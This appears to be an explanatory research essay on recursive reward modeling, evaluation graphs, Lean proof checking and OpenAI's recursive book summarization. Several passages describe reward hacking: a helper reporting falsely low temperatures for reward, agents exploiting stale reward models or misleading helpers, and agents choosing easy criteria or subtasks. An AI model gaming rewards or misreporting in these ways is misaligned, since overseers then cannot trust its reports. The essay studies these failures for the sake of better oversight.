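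In the forum thread about the DeepMind proposal, Christiano wrote that a person isn't essential to iterated amplification. He thought it reasonably likely that the process would start from a simple "core" of corrigible reasoning, meaning reasoning that keeps an agent open to correction by people. He expected the resulting systems to still interact extensively with people. With such a core, people would not need to judge thousands of leaf outputs, but they would need good reason to believe that the core works as intended. A mistake in that earlier judgment would affect everything built on the core.

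Wei Dai raised a different problem in the same thread. People's judgment is known to be safe only for a narrow range of situations, and a very capable AI system could quickly change the user's surroundings beyond that range. Leike called the problem obviously important but considered it outside the scope of the paper, which deals with aligning one agent to one user. He said the person in the loop must be trustworthy, or at least notice when their judgment is unreliable and turn to a fallback or ask for help.

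Dai replied that this problem arises with a single user too. He imagined a user that is itself an AI system and has learned sensible values only for familiar situations. In unfamiliar situations, it answers with a mix of "I don't know" and random guesses. An agent that acts on the guesses does what this user says it wants, but few people would call the result aligned.

Dai's point adds a condition to the definition of a leaf task, because people may be able to judge only some of the possible outputs. An engineer who knows how warm a phone can get in the hand may have no reliable sense of the limit for a chip implanted in the body. Training also tends to make outputs less familiar, so people may keep judging a task after it has stopped being a leaf task.

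Li and colleagues argue that human judgment is an "ineliminable structural requirement" of AI systems that serve human purposes. They use the term anchor for any point where outside information or human-authorized standards enter a system. In their central proof, they suppose that two runs of a system leave identical records, but the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both runs, so one verdict is wrong. Adding more monitors does not help if they read the same record.

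The proof explains why an evaluation graph needs information from outside itself, but it does not show that a person has to provide it. A thermometer or a literature search could also do so. Li and colleagues argue separately that people are needed because only people or institutions have the authority to set and revise the goals of a system that serves them. That is reasonable, but it follows largely from limiting the discussion to systems that serve human purposes.

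They also prove that no program can decide, for every possible system, whether the system will always keep its goal. This does not show that people would do better, either. They grant in their supplement that a source able to settle all such questions would have to do something no computer can, and that showing people can do it would take a separate argument.

An evaluation graph can therefore get facts about the world without a person, but if it is meant to serve people, a person has to supply the standards for using those facts. For example, a simulator can predict that a phone's case will reach 45 degrees, but a person still has to decide whether that is too hot.

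### Programs as judges

Proof checking takes this division of labor furthest. Mathematicians write proofs as code in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. The organization that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and announced "full confidence" in the result. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect them all.

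Such a checker is well suited to judging attempts during training because it gives the same result every time and can check any number of them. The person only has to read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses what was meant. According to the Lean reference manual, the check is meaningful only if the reader believes that the formal statement matches its intended meaning and trusts the imported libraries, and if nobody has added unsound axioms.

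Formal statements can be easy to misread. Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negative numbers, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and the harmless-looking claim that (a − b) + b = a is false for a = 2 and b = 3. A reader can also miss that a theorem's assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel will accept a trivial proof.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited about 10,000 formal problems across 13 versions of five widely used test sets in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. Their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings and mechanically confirmed 398 faults, though the versions overlap and some faults count more than once. They also describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success without a proper kernel check. At least three proofs claimed by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug before Lean's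 developers fixed it.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, concludes that Lean code is an important signal, but that people need to run some tests first if an AI system wrote it. The post discusses the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, many with Lean code attached. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, the post reports that the code for about 38 of 290 results does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a more limited corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but anyone who assumed it did would have been wrong even if Lean's kernel made no error.

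A written proof can also be wrong even when the formal proof that comes with it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a wrong proof. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. When they asked the chatbot to turn this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result.

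They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper relies on four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version requires five. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Lean check is enough for someone who wants to know if the theorem is true, but a person still has to judge the paper's own argument if someone wants to rely on it.

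In another case, experts disagreed about whether the statement was the right one. OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a mathematical object. Proving this is the first half of a famous prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code correspond to the problem. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

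Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem accepts this kind of existence proof only if it also establishes further properties, which OpenAI's proof does not. He disputes the physicists' judgment that the formal statement matches the prize problem, not the kernel's verdict.

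## How the training signal passes from one level to the next

Agents at every level of the evaluation graph learn by reward modeling, so the same few steps repeat all the way up.

### The procedure

Let x be an output a person has to judge, and let y1, ..., ym be the reports m helper agents write about it. The person's verdict, given those reports, is h(x, y1, ..., ym). A leaf task has no reports, so its verdict is h(x).

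1. Start with the leaf tasks. Each helper produces outputs, people judge them unaided, a reward model learns to predict the judgments, and the helper trains on the reward model's scores.
2. Once people are satisfied with a helper, either freeze it, so that it no longer changes, or keep updating it during the steps below.
3. Take an agent one level up whose helpers are all ready. The agent produces an output x, and each helper reads x and returns a report.
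4. Show a person x together with y1, ..., ym, and record the verdict h(x, y1, ..., ym). If the person is comparing two outputs, the helpers report on both.
5. Fit a new reward model to these verdicts, with the same comparison formula as for unaided judgments.
6. Train the agent on the new reward model's scores, and keep collecting verdicts on its newer outputs.
7. Treat this agent as a helper and repeat from step 2 until the main agent is ready.

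In the phone chip's graph, x is first a heat report, y1 is the power table and y2 is the cooling summary. If the heat report assumes that the chip draws 4 watts but the power table adds up to 6 watts, the person marks the heat report down. Later, x is a whole chip design and the heat report is one of the y's.

### What crosses between levels

Each helper's report goes up the graph to the people judging the next agent, and it affects that agent through the verdicts it helps them reach. The helper's reward does not need to be passed up. For example, if the heat helper's reward model scores a report 2.3, the chip designer's reward model never receives that number.

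Gradients do not need to pass from one level to the next. The training algorithm uses a gradient to determine how to change each weight in a network to raise the reward. Computing a gradient through several networks requires an unbroken chain of arithmetic from the weights to the reward, and a person who reads a report and forms an opinion breaks that chain.

Passing rewards between levels could even do harm. If the user rewarded the heat helper whenever the chip got a good verdict, the helper could earn reward by reporting low temperatures, however hot the chip ran. Its reward should instead come from people's judgment of the report itself. OpenAI also kept each task's reward within that task in its project on summarizing whole books. The objection game is a partial exception, because the helper's reward there depends on the verdict on the main agent's plan. But that helper wins only when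 the plan is judged bad, so it has no reason to make the plan look good.

Leike and colleagues say one advantage of reward modeling is that the user does not have to solve the credit assignment problem, which means working out which of many actions caused a good or bad outcome. A person who finds that a chip runs too hot doesn't need to know which of a thousand design steps caused it, because reinforcement learning can identify the step by trial and error. In an evaluation graph, reinforcement learning does this separately at each node. If the chip got a bad verdict because the heat report was wrong, training the chip designer won't correct the helper that wrote the report, so someone has to judge the report itself.

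A diagram of what influences what in training makes the path of the signal easier to follow. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew one for reward modeling, in which the feedback at step i is

D_i = G(S_1, A_1, ..., S_i, A_i; Θ)

Here S and A are the situations the agent has met and the actions it has taken. Θ stands for the person's preferences, which nobody can observe directly, and G is the process that turns all of this into feedback. The reward is

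R_i = M(S_i | D_1, ..., D_{i−1})

which is the score that the reward model M gives the current situation after learning from all earlier feedback. For the recursive version, Everitt and colleagues leave the diagram as it is and treat the agents trained earlier as part of G.

The person's preferences reach the reward only through the feedback, so a helper that distorts the feedback distorts the reward too. The agent's own actions also enter G, so a chip-designing agent can get better feedback by designing a better chip or by designing one that the heat helper misreads. Retraining a helper changes G even if the person's preferences stay the same. The diagram does not show how the helpers inside G were trained. Each helper has its own diagram, where the person's preferences enter again through judgments of that helper's reports.

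### Distilling the graph into one reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and people could not supply that many if they had to work through the whole tree of helpers each time. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike proposed to "essentially distill this whole tree" of helpers and people into one model. The model predicts the evaluation that the tree would produce, and the main agent trains on those predictions.

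Such a model could receive the output x alone or x together with the reports. If it receives only the chip schematic, it must learn to detect heat problems itself to predict what a person would have decided after reading the heat report. The helpers then do not have to run while the chip designer trains. If the model also receives the reports, the prediction is easier, but every helper has to run on every design. Leike's description of one model standing in for the whole tree fits the version without reports better.

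In their 2018 experiments on iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues trained a model to imitate only the person's part, which was to choose the next subquestion and combine the replies. Copies of the agent still answered the subquestions. A hand-coded program played the person, and training required between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to it, depending on the task. Learning the same tasks from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need far more calls, but they also expected that learning to divide a task would often remain much easier than learning the task itself.

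In an evaluation graph, imitating only the person would mean training a model to judge a heat report with access to the power table. The reports would still exist, so someone could check them when a verdict seemed odd. A single model that scores the schematic directly takes less compute to run but leaves only the score to inspect.

Christiano and colleagues also suggested that in many important applications they would learn a reward function from the person and the copies together, then train the agent to maximize it. This is close to distilling an evaluation graph.

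### What a full check costs

Suppose a graph has three levels and each judgment above the leaves uses three helpers' reports. To check one output fully, people judge the output itself, the three reports on it, and the three reports behind each of those:

1 + 3 + 9 = 13 judgments

With m helpers per judgment and L levels, judging one output takes 1 + m + m² + ... + m^(L−1) human judgments. If that comes to 13, judging 10,000 outputs takes 130,000 human judgments. If people instead judge only 1,000 outputs this way and a reward model learns to predict their verdicts, they make 13,000 judgments and the model scores the other 9,000 outputs.

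| Levels | Judgments for one output | For 1,000 outputs | For 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 13 | 13,000 | 130,000 |
| 4 | 40 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 5 | 121 | 121,000 | 1,210,000 |

Leike, Wu and Yeh, who worked on OpenAI's experiments with machine-written critiques, reported that a person needs about 10 minutes to evaluate a summary. At that pace, 13,000 judgments would take one person about 2,170 hours, a little over a working year, and 130,000 would take nearly eleven working years.

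Without recursion, distillation may hardly be necessary. According to *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 post, improving a language model of GPT-3's size took about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, and people could have labeled every episode by hand. But a full check of those episodes at three levels of recursion would take 3.9 million judgments.

Only one of the 13 judgments for each fully labeled chip design trains the main agent's reward model. The other 12 are for training and auditing the helpers. Fully labeling 1,000 designs produces 1,000 verdicts for the main agent's model, 3,000 for the middle level, and 9,000 for the leaves. A user who already trusts the helpers can make just one judgment per chip, based on their three reports.

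Between full checks and full trust lies the random checking that Leike suggested in 2023. If people check each report with probability p, and check the reports behind a checked report with probability p as well, the expected number of judgments per output is

1 + 3p + 9p²

With p at one in ten, that is 1.39 judgments per output, so judging 10,000 outputs takes about 13,900 judgments. This is slightly more work than labeling 1,000 outputs fully and distilling, but a person looks at every one of the 10,000 outputs.

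Combining the two methods would reduce the number of judgments needed for 1,000 outputs to about 1,390. But people would then check only about 90 leaf-level reports. If one leaf-level report in a hundred contained a serious error, there would be a 40% chance that none of those 90 did, and the user would not learn of the problem.

### Keeping the distilled model current

A distilled reward model is accurate for outputs like the ones people labeled, but training moves the agent away from those outputs. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's scores kept rising while the real game score collapsed. Fresh feedback on the agent's current behavior can prevent this, as with the missed spiders in Hero.

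In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how much fresh feedback is enough. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for an expert whose judgments were scarce. The expert wrote long comments on each story before scoring it out of 100. Training directly on these scores used on the order of 100,000 judgments and raised the average score by 39 points.

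They then replaced the expert during training with a reward model made from Qwen3-8B itself. Without training on the expert's judgments, the reward model recovered at most 8% of the gain. When it learned from 20,000 expert judgments at the start and 10,000 more after every 800 training steps, it recovered the whole gain with a third of the judgments. A schedule of 3,000 at the start and 1,500 after every 500 steps recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer judgments. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for AI alignment experiments, and the method recovered the full gain with a tenth of the judgments.

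A reward model that learned only from the expert's scores became exploitable within 200 training steps of every update. One that learned only from the expert's written comments did as well as one that learned from both. If this carries over to evaluation graphs, the user should keep people's reasons for their verdicts, and perhaps the helpers' reports, to train the distilled model.

Checking the distilled model also takes many human judgments. Ye and Benton needed about a thousand expert judgments to measure cleanly how well the reward model agreed with the expert. In a three-level graph with full checks, testing whether the reward model still predicts the graph's verdicts would take 13,000 human judgments. Training sometimes lowered the expert's scores even while the reward model and the expert still agreed fairly well, so good agreement did not guarantee that training helped.

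Ye and Benton tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. Their expert was a single AI model that needed no help to judge the work. In an evaluation graph, the whole structure of people and helpers fills the expert's role, and its judgments may be less consistent.

### One level at a time or all together

The procedure above trains one level at a time, which gives each agent a fixed target and lets people test a helper before anyone depends on it. Leike and colleagues consider joint training instead so that each agent trains on the right distribution, meaning that a helper practices on the kind of outputs it will later have to judge.

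Training the heat helper first means training it on chips from some other source, perhaps old commercial designs. Suppose the chip designer later learns to stack memory on top of the processor, which traps heat between the layers. The heat helper was not trained on stacked chips, so it may wrongly report a safe temperature. The designer then gets a high reward and stacks more memory. A frozen helper cannot correct this mistake, but one that keeps training can, if people keep judging its reports on the designer's newest chips.

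Changing a helper at the bottom of the tree causes a different problem, because feedback collected before and after the change no longer means the same thing. Suppose the user improves the power helper, whose table had left out the power the chip draws when idle. The heat report for the same chip now gives 46 degrees instead of 43. A person who passed the chip at 43 degrees might fail it at 46, but the chip designer's reward model was trained on the old verdict. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, this is a change in G.

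When a helper agent changes, every verdict above it may be out of date. Judgments of leaf tasks stay valid because they do not depend on any report. If the user has stored the reports along with the verdicts, people need to revisit only the cases where a report has changed enough to matter. Without those records, they would have to redo all the verdicts above the helper.

Joint training makes this happen continuously. Christiano and colleagues met the problem in 2018, when they ran four processes at once:

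- The stand-in for the person answered questions with help from copies of the agent, and the software recorded every decision.
- A second model learned to imitate those decisions.
- The imitator, also with help from copies, answered many more questions.
- The agent learned to predict the imitator's answers.

The agent's replies were random at first and slowly improved, so the imitator had to keep learning how the person would respond to better replies. The copies of the agent that helped the imitator therefore used a running average of the agent's weights over the last 1,000 or so training batches, instead of its latest weights. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable without slowing it much. An evaluation graph could do the same, with people reading reports from a slightly older and steadier version of each helper.

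The user can also alternate, training the main agent for a while with the helpers fixed, then updating the helpers on the main agent's recent outputs, collecting new verdicts and continuing. Ye and Benton do this with a reward model rather than helpers, updating it every few hundred steps. The best interval between updates probably depends on how fast the main agent's outputs change, and nobody has measured it for an evaluation graph.

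Leike and colleagues add a reason to keep the reward models in particular reliable. When an agent begins to fail in unfamiliar situations, further training can sometimes correct it if its reward model still works. If the reward model has failed, further training pushes the agent toward the wrong behavior.

### Rewards at every node in recursive agents

A similar question about where the reward should go arises when agents hand subtasks to copies of themselves. These agents form trees that divide up the work rather than its evaluation, but researchers have compared rewarding each node separately with giving all nodes one shared reward.

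*Recursive Agent Optimization* gives each copy of the model a reward for its own task, plus a bonus for the subtasks it hands out:

reward = own success + λ × (average success of its direct subtasks)

With λ at 0.4, a copy that succeeds while one of its two subtasks fails gets a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 1.2. The bonus uses the average subtask success because the model launched many easy and unnecessary subtasks when the researchers tried a bonus for the number of successful ones. Its success rate then collapsed after about 40 training steps.

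Much of the testing used a crafting game in which making an item may require making several others first. The researchers trained one version with a separate reward at each node and another in which every copy received the reward of the top agent. They also varied how much each depth of the tree counted in training, since the many small tasks at the bottom can drown out the few at the top. The success rates after 100 training steps were:

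| | Every depth counts equally | Every attempt counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Each node gets its own reward | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Every node gets the top agent's reward | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Separate rewards were better by 10 points with one weighting and 14 with the other. A likely explanation is credit assignment, since a shared reward penalizes copies that did their part correctly when the top agent fails. The result gives some support for keeping rewards within nodes in an evaluation graph too, although a helper there reports on another agent's work instead of doing part of it.

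The rewards in these experiments came from automated checks rather than people. In the crafting game, a program checked whether each copy had made its item. The questions about very long transcripts and the web research tasks had known final answers, but the subtasks that the model invented did not, so GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, judged whether each subtask had succeeded. *Recursive Agent Optimization* also describes an existing system, Kimi K2.5, that trains only the coordinating agent and keeps its workers fixed at an older version. This keeps the workers' behavior stable while the coordinator trains, but they never learn from the new kinds of subtask it gives them.

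Judging every node with an outside model takes a lot of compute, which *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* tries to reduce. Before handing out a subtask, the agent writes a short list of weighted success criteria, which it cannot change once the work starts. When the subtask ends, the same model scores the result against the list, and that score is the reward for the copy that did the work. The top agent still gets its reward from a program that checks the final result.

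If the final reward trained both an agent's work and the criteria it writes to judge that work, the agent could drift toward criteria that are easy to satisfy, and scores might rise without the work improving. The researchers therefore trained the writing of criteria separately. They ran the same subtask eight times from the same starting point, had a program or an outside language model label each attempt as a success or a failure, and rewarded criteria that scored the successes above the failures by a set margin. For example, if the margin is 0.2 and the criteria give a success 0.7 and a failure 0.6, the penalty is 0.2 − (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.1.

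A third reward trained agents to divide work. If the top agent succeeded, each handover received a reward equal to the share of the tree's lowest-level subtasks that fell under it, so a handover covering four of ten received 0.4. Training switched among the three rewards, with 16 steps for doing the work, 2 for dividing it and 2 for writing criteria.

The method's success rate on the crafting game was 74.3%, compared with 68.9% for Recursive Agent Optimization. On a cooking game in which several agents share one kitchen, the rates were 65.1% and 51.9%. Most of the gain in the cooking game came from training the criteria. The success rate was 51.1% with untrained criteria and no reward for dividing the work, and training the criteria alone raised it to 60.3%.

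Training on the cooking game took about 35,800 calls to the outside judge, compared with 147,800 for Recursive Agent Optimization. This resembles distillation, because a limited number of outside verdicts train a scorer that takes little compute and then supplies most of the rewards. Another experiment added a reward for criteria simply for spreading the scores apart, which needs no outside verdicts. On the crafting game, this lowered the success rate from 74.8% to 65.8%, since criteria can separate two attempts clearly and still prefer the wrong one.

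The tests covered one small model and two artificial games. A program gave the outside verdicts on subtasks in the crafting game, and a language model gave them in the cooking game, so people judged none of the subtasks. Grounding such a system in human feedback would require people to supply the 35,800 verdicts, which would take about 600 hours at one minute each. For subtasks too hard to judge in a minute, they would need reports from helpers of their own.

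## A working example: summarizing whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize entire books, mostly novels, through a tree of tasks in which people supplied the judgments at every level. Leike and Christiano managed the team. The models were from the GPT-3 family, with 6 billion or 175 billion parameters. They could take in only 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) at a time, and the books averaged more than 100,000 words.

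### The tree of summaries

A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, usually at a paragraph break. The model summarized every passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. Wu and colleagues count heights from the bottom, starting at 0, so their height 0 is level 1 of an evaluation graph. For a typical book the tree looks like this:

| Height | Level | What the model summarizes | Longest summary | Tasks per book |
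|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | about 200 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 to 13 summaries from height 0 | 192 tokens | about 20 |
| 2 | 3 | up to 8 summaries from height 1 | 384 tokens | about 3 |
| 3 | 4 | the summaries from height 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

(Wu and colleagues report the first two counts, and the other two follow from the group sizes.) A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also received as many summaries of the preceding passages as would fit. Higher in the tree, it received the preceding summaries from the same depth.

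Every task in the tree is to shorten a text, so one model did all of them. Wu and colleagues first tried separate models for heights 0 and 1, but a single model worked better. A program, not the model, divided the book, choosing the cuts partly at random. Moving the cuts changed the final summary considerably.

### Collecting the judgments

Paid labelers first wrote summaries, and the model learned to imitate them. The labelers then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and their choices were used to train the summarizer through ordinary reward modeling, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version. They judged coverage, accuracy and coherence, and higher in the tree they also considered whether a summary described larger arcs instead of listing events. They judged each summary relative to its length, so that longer ones were not preferred just for containing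 more.

Labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage at height 0, 4 minutes to write a summary of it and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. They usually compared three summaries of the same passage, so they read it once for three comparisons. Including reading time, each comparison took about 1.8 minutes, while a written summary took 6.5.

Training moved up the tree in three phases:

1. **First leaves.** The model trained only on the 10 to 13 passages at the start of each book.
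2. **First subtree.** It also trained on the single height 1 task that combines those passages.
3. **Full tree.** It trained on tasks from anywhere in the tree.

Labeling summaries of bad summaries would have wasted time, so Wu and colleagues moved up a level only when the lower summaries looked good enough, which they judged ad hoc. Looking back, they thought even the lowest-level tasks were too big, and that they would have seen progress much sooner with shorter passages. Reward modeling had worked better in an earlier OpenAI project on short Reddit posts.

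In reinforcement learning, each summary was its own episode, and its reward did not pass to other nodes. If a passage summary leaves out a clue that the ending depends on, the book summary gets worse, but the passage summary loses no reward as a result. Only the labelers who compare summaries of that passage can penalize the omission, and they do not know how the book ends.

### Judging a summary without the book

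Labelers could work higher in the tree without reading the book because Wu and colleagues told them to judge each summary only against the text the model had been given. At height 1, that text is at most 13 summaries of 128 tokens, or about 1,250 words. Across the tree, labelers generally took 10 to 15 minutes to write a summary or make a set of three comparisons, though the short passages at height 0 took less. Reading a whole book took a labeler over 12 hours on average and summarizing it took another hour, which is more than fifty times as long per data point. In the time they spent producing about 100,000 summaries and comparisons, the labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

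The drawback of this saving is that a person who judges a summary of summaries cannot see what the lower level left out or got wrong. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he means for a dance, but the passage does not, and the model wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A labeler who compares summaries one level up sees only this version, and may well prefer the summary that mentions the proposal.

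Labelers who had read whole books rated the final summaries significantly lower than labelers rated the individual tasks at any height in the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate at each depth. The gap also means that the judgments used in training overestimated the quality of the finished summaries.

Wu and colleagues describe a better arrangement that they did not build. Labelers would judge each summary against the full passage it covers, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and returning to the book's text when those were confusing or contradictory. The models' short context prevented this, and it would also have complicated the software and made the labelers' work somewhat harder.

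### What the trained models achieved

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a reading website. The models had not seen any of them. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The reading alone comes to almost 1,000 hours, so although the method reduced the human effort needed for training, evaluation still required people who had read the books.

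In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), more than 5% of the best large model's summaries scored 6, which was about the average score for human-written summaries, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, the models' summaries were still significantly worse than the human ones. The abstract describes the 5% as a share of books, but it is a share of summaries, and each model wrote three per book.

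With 175 billion parameters, reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation alone. With 6 billion the gain was smaller. The models trained by reinforcement learning had also used much more human data, so Wu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on the first leaves with the smaller model:

- 5,000 written summaries plus 5,000 comparisons did about as well as 10,000 written summaries.
- 10,000 written summaries plus 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than 20,000 written summaries.

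Comparisons were also more than three times as fast to collect, so the advantage per hour of human work was larger still.

Training on the full tree did not beat training on the first subtree alone, and the last full-tree model was worse than the one before it at every height. Wu and colleagues noticed this decline before the final test and used the earlier model for their other results. They offer several possible reasons. They had barely tuned the largest models. Labelers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so the training signal was noisier higher up the tree. Only about a third of the tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning were at height 0, compared with nearly nine tenths of the tasks in a real book. None of these reasons explains why more training made the model worse, and Wu and colleagues could not rule out a bug.

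This result is disappointing for recursive reward modeling, because the recursion happens in the full tree. Feedback from the first 14 or so tasks of each book was enough to reach the best quality achieved, so human judgments from higher in the tree added nothing measurable. This is probably because shortening a list of summaries resembles shortening a page of a novel, so the model could apply what it learned on one to the other. The same transfer can't be assumed in an evaluation graph for a chip, where a heat report and a power table have little in common.

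The model also trains on inputs that an earlier version of it wrote, which leads to what Wu and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift. As the model improves, its summaries change, so tasks above height 0 get inputs unlike those in training. The shift is larger for tasks higher in the tree and later in the book. Wu and colleagues did not measure it systematically, but they found that more training at height 0 generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1. Better inputs may explain this, but the same model also wrote the height 1 summaries, so it may just have become a better summarizer.

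### The mistakes

The labelers' most common complaint was that the model confused characters. In one summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, Mo dies in a crash and later watches her mother at a wedding. In the book, Finn dies and watches over her family as a ghost, while her best friend, Mo, survives. A short passage may not identify its narrator, and a wrong name in one summary carries into every summary built from it. Readers gave this summary a 2, while the best human summary averaged 6.3.

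Other summaries missed the point of the book. A summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. The models also put too much weight on early chapters, handled flashbacks badly and tended to list events. Wu and colleagues doubt that more training would fix all of this. If an author builds up a character's resentment through dozens of small details, each may be too minor for any chapter summary, and the theme never reaches the summary of the whole book. Summaries of the six nonfiction books in the test did much better than those of the novels, and four of the six were among the five books with the highest average ratings.

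A small experiment by Wu and colleagues hints that the lower summaries are more useful when they are written for a known purpose. They used the model to answer 100 questions about books from a standard test, and its ordinary book summaries contained the correct answer to 10 of them. When they added the question to the instructions at every step of the tree, the summaries contained the correct answer to 29. A summary written for a known question can keep relevant details that a general summary would drop because they looked unimportant at the time. This favors Leike's design, in which each helper reports on a property that the user has already named, although running the whole tree again for each question takes a lot of computation.

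### Why the authors call it "a form of" recursive reward modeling

Wu and colleagues write that their approach can be considered a form of recursive reward modeling if the purpose of the lower summaries is seen as helping people evaluate the higher ones. The condition is needed because the lower summaries are also all the model has to work from when it writes the higher ones.

In OpenAI's project, the model that writes the final summary never sees the book. Leike and colleagues proposed dividing only the judging, so an agent would read the whole novel and write a summary, and people would judge it with the help of chapter summaries. OpenAI's method is closer to iterated amplification, and Wu and colleagues describe it as an instance of that approach, with a fixed way of dividing the task and training that starts at the leaves.

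The difference matters when a chapter summary leaves out a clue. In OpenAI's project, neither the model nor the labeler has the clue, so the final summary omits it and nobody notices. If the agent has read the whole novel, it may mention the clue, but a person relying on the chapter summary might think the agent made it up and rate its summary lower. Training would then teach the agent to leave out true things that the helpers missed.

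Wu and colleagues did not train a model to summarize a whole book in one step. They mention distillation as a way to do it, but it would have needed a much larger context window and saved little computation, since most of it happens at the leaves. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) nevertheless listed the book project first among the examples of its main research direction, which it described as based on recursive reward modeling.

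### Recursive summaries against reading the whole book

Within three years, some models could read a whole novel at once, so researchers could ask whether splitting the book still helped. They mostly kept the recursive procedure but, instead of training a model for it, instructed one to summarize passages and merge the summaries. *BooookScore* (2023) compared this merging with updating a single running summary passage by passage. Merging gave more coherent summaries, though possibly with less detail.

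Coherence can be judged from the summary alone, but faithfulness to the book cannot. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, therefore hired 14 people who had already read novels published in 2023 or 2024. They checked 3,158 claims from 130 summaries of 26 books:

| Model | Tokens read at a time | Claims faithful to the book |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% |
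| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% |

The average book had 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus usually read all of it in one pass. That may explain its lead, but it may also just be a better model, since Kim and colleagues did not test it with short passages. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo offer the closest to a fair comparison, and they performed about equally well although GPT-4 Turbo read about fifty times as much at a time. Readers complained less often about the order of events with the two models that read long stretches, but those models also put too much weight on the endings of books, while OpenAI's 2021 model had the opposite fault.

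In the study, an annotator needed about 11 hours to check the five summaries of one book, not counting the time spent reading it. AI checkers were not accurate enough to replace annotators. The best one, Claude 3 Opus given the entire book, scored 0.58 at spotting false claims, on a scale where 1 means finding them all without false alarms.

Two later studies more directly compare splitting a text with summarizing it in one pass, and their results disagree. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o summarize scientific articles and collections of news stories. An automatic checker rated the summaries made by recursive merging and by running updates as less faithful than single-pass summaries on every dataset. Most of these texts were only a few thousand words long, though, so they fit easily in the model's context and splitting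 could only lose information.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, used 194 literary works published after 2022, which averaged 133,000 tokens. Their one-pass model, Llama 3.1, could read 128,000, so they cut off the ends of longer books. They scored each summary by how well its facts matched those in an expert's summary, and checked every claim by hand for one novel. With the larger version of the model they found:

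| Method | Match with expert summary | Correct claims, one novel |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 35.2 | 60.0% |
| Recursive merging | 42.2 | 59.1% |
| Recursive merging plus sentences from the book | 45.6 | 72.7% |
| Merging sentences from the book only | 23.5 | 48.8% |

Splitting the book helped the summaries cover what the expert thought important, but did not make them more accurate. The percentages suggest that most of these summaries contained only about twenty claims, so 59.1% and 60.0% are practically the same. The third method, in which the model merges summaries with key sentences from the original beside them, did improve accuracy. This method is close to what Wu and colleagues wished they had done for their labelers, and its results suggest that an evaluation graph should pass up some of the original evidence with each report. Merging the key sentences without the summaries did worst,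 partly because the results dwelt on side details.

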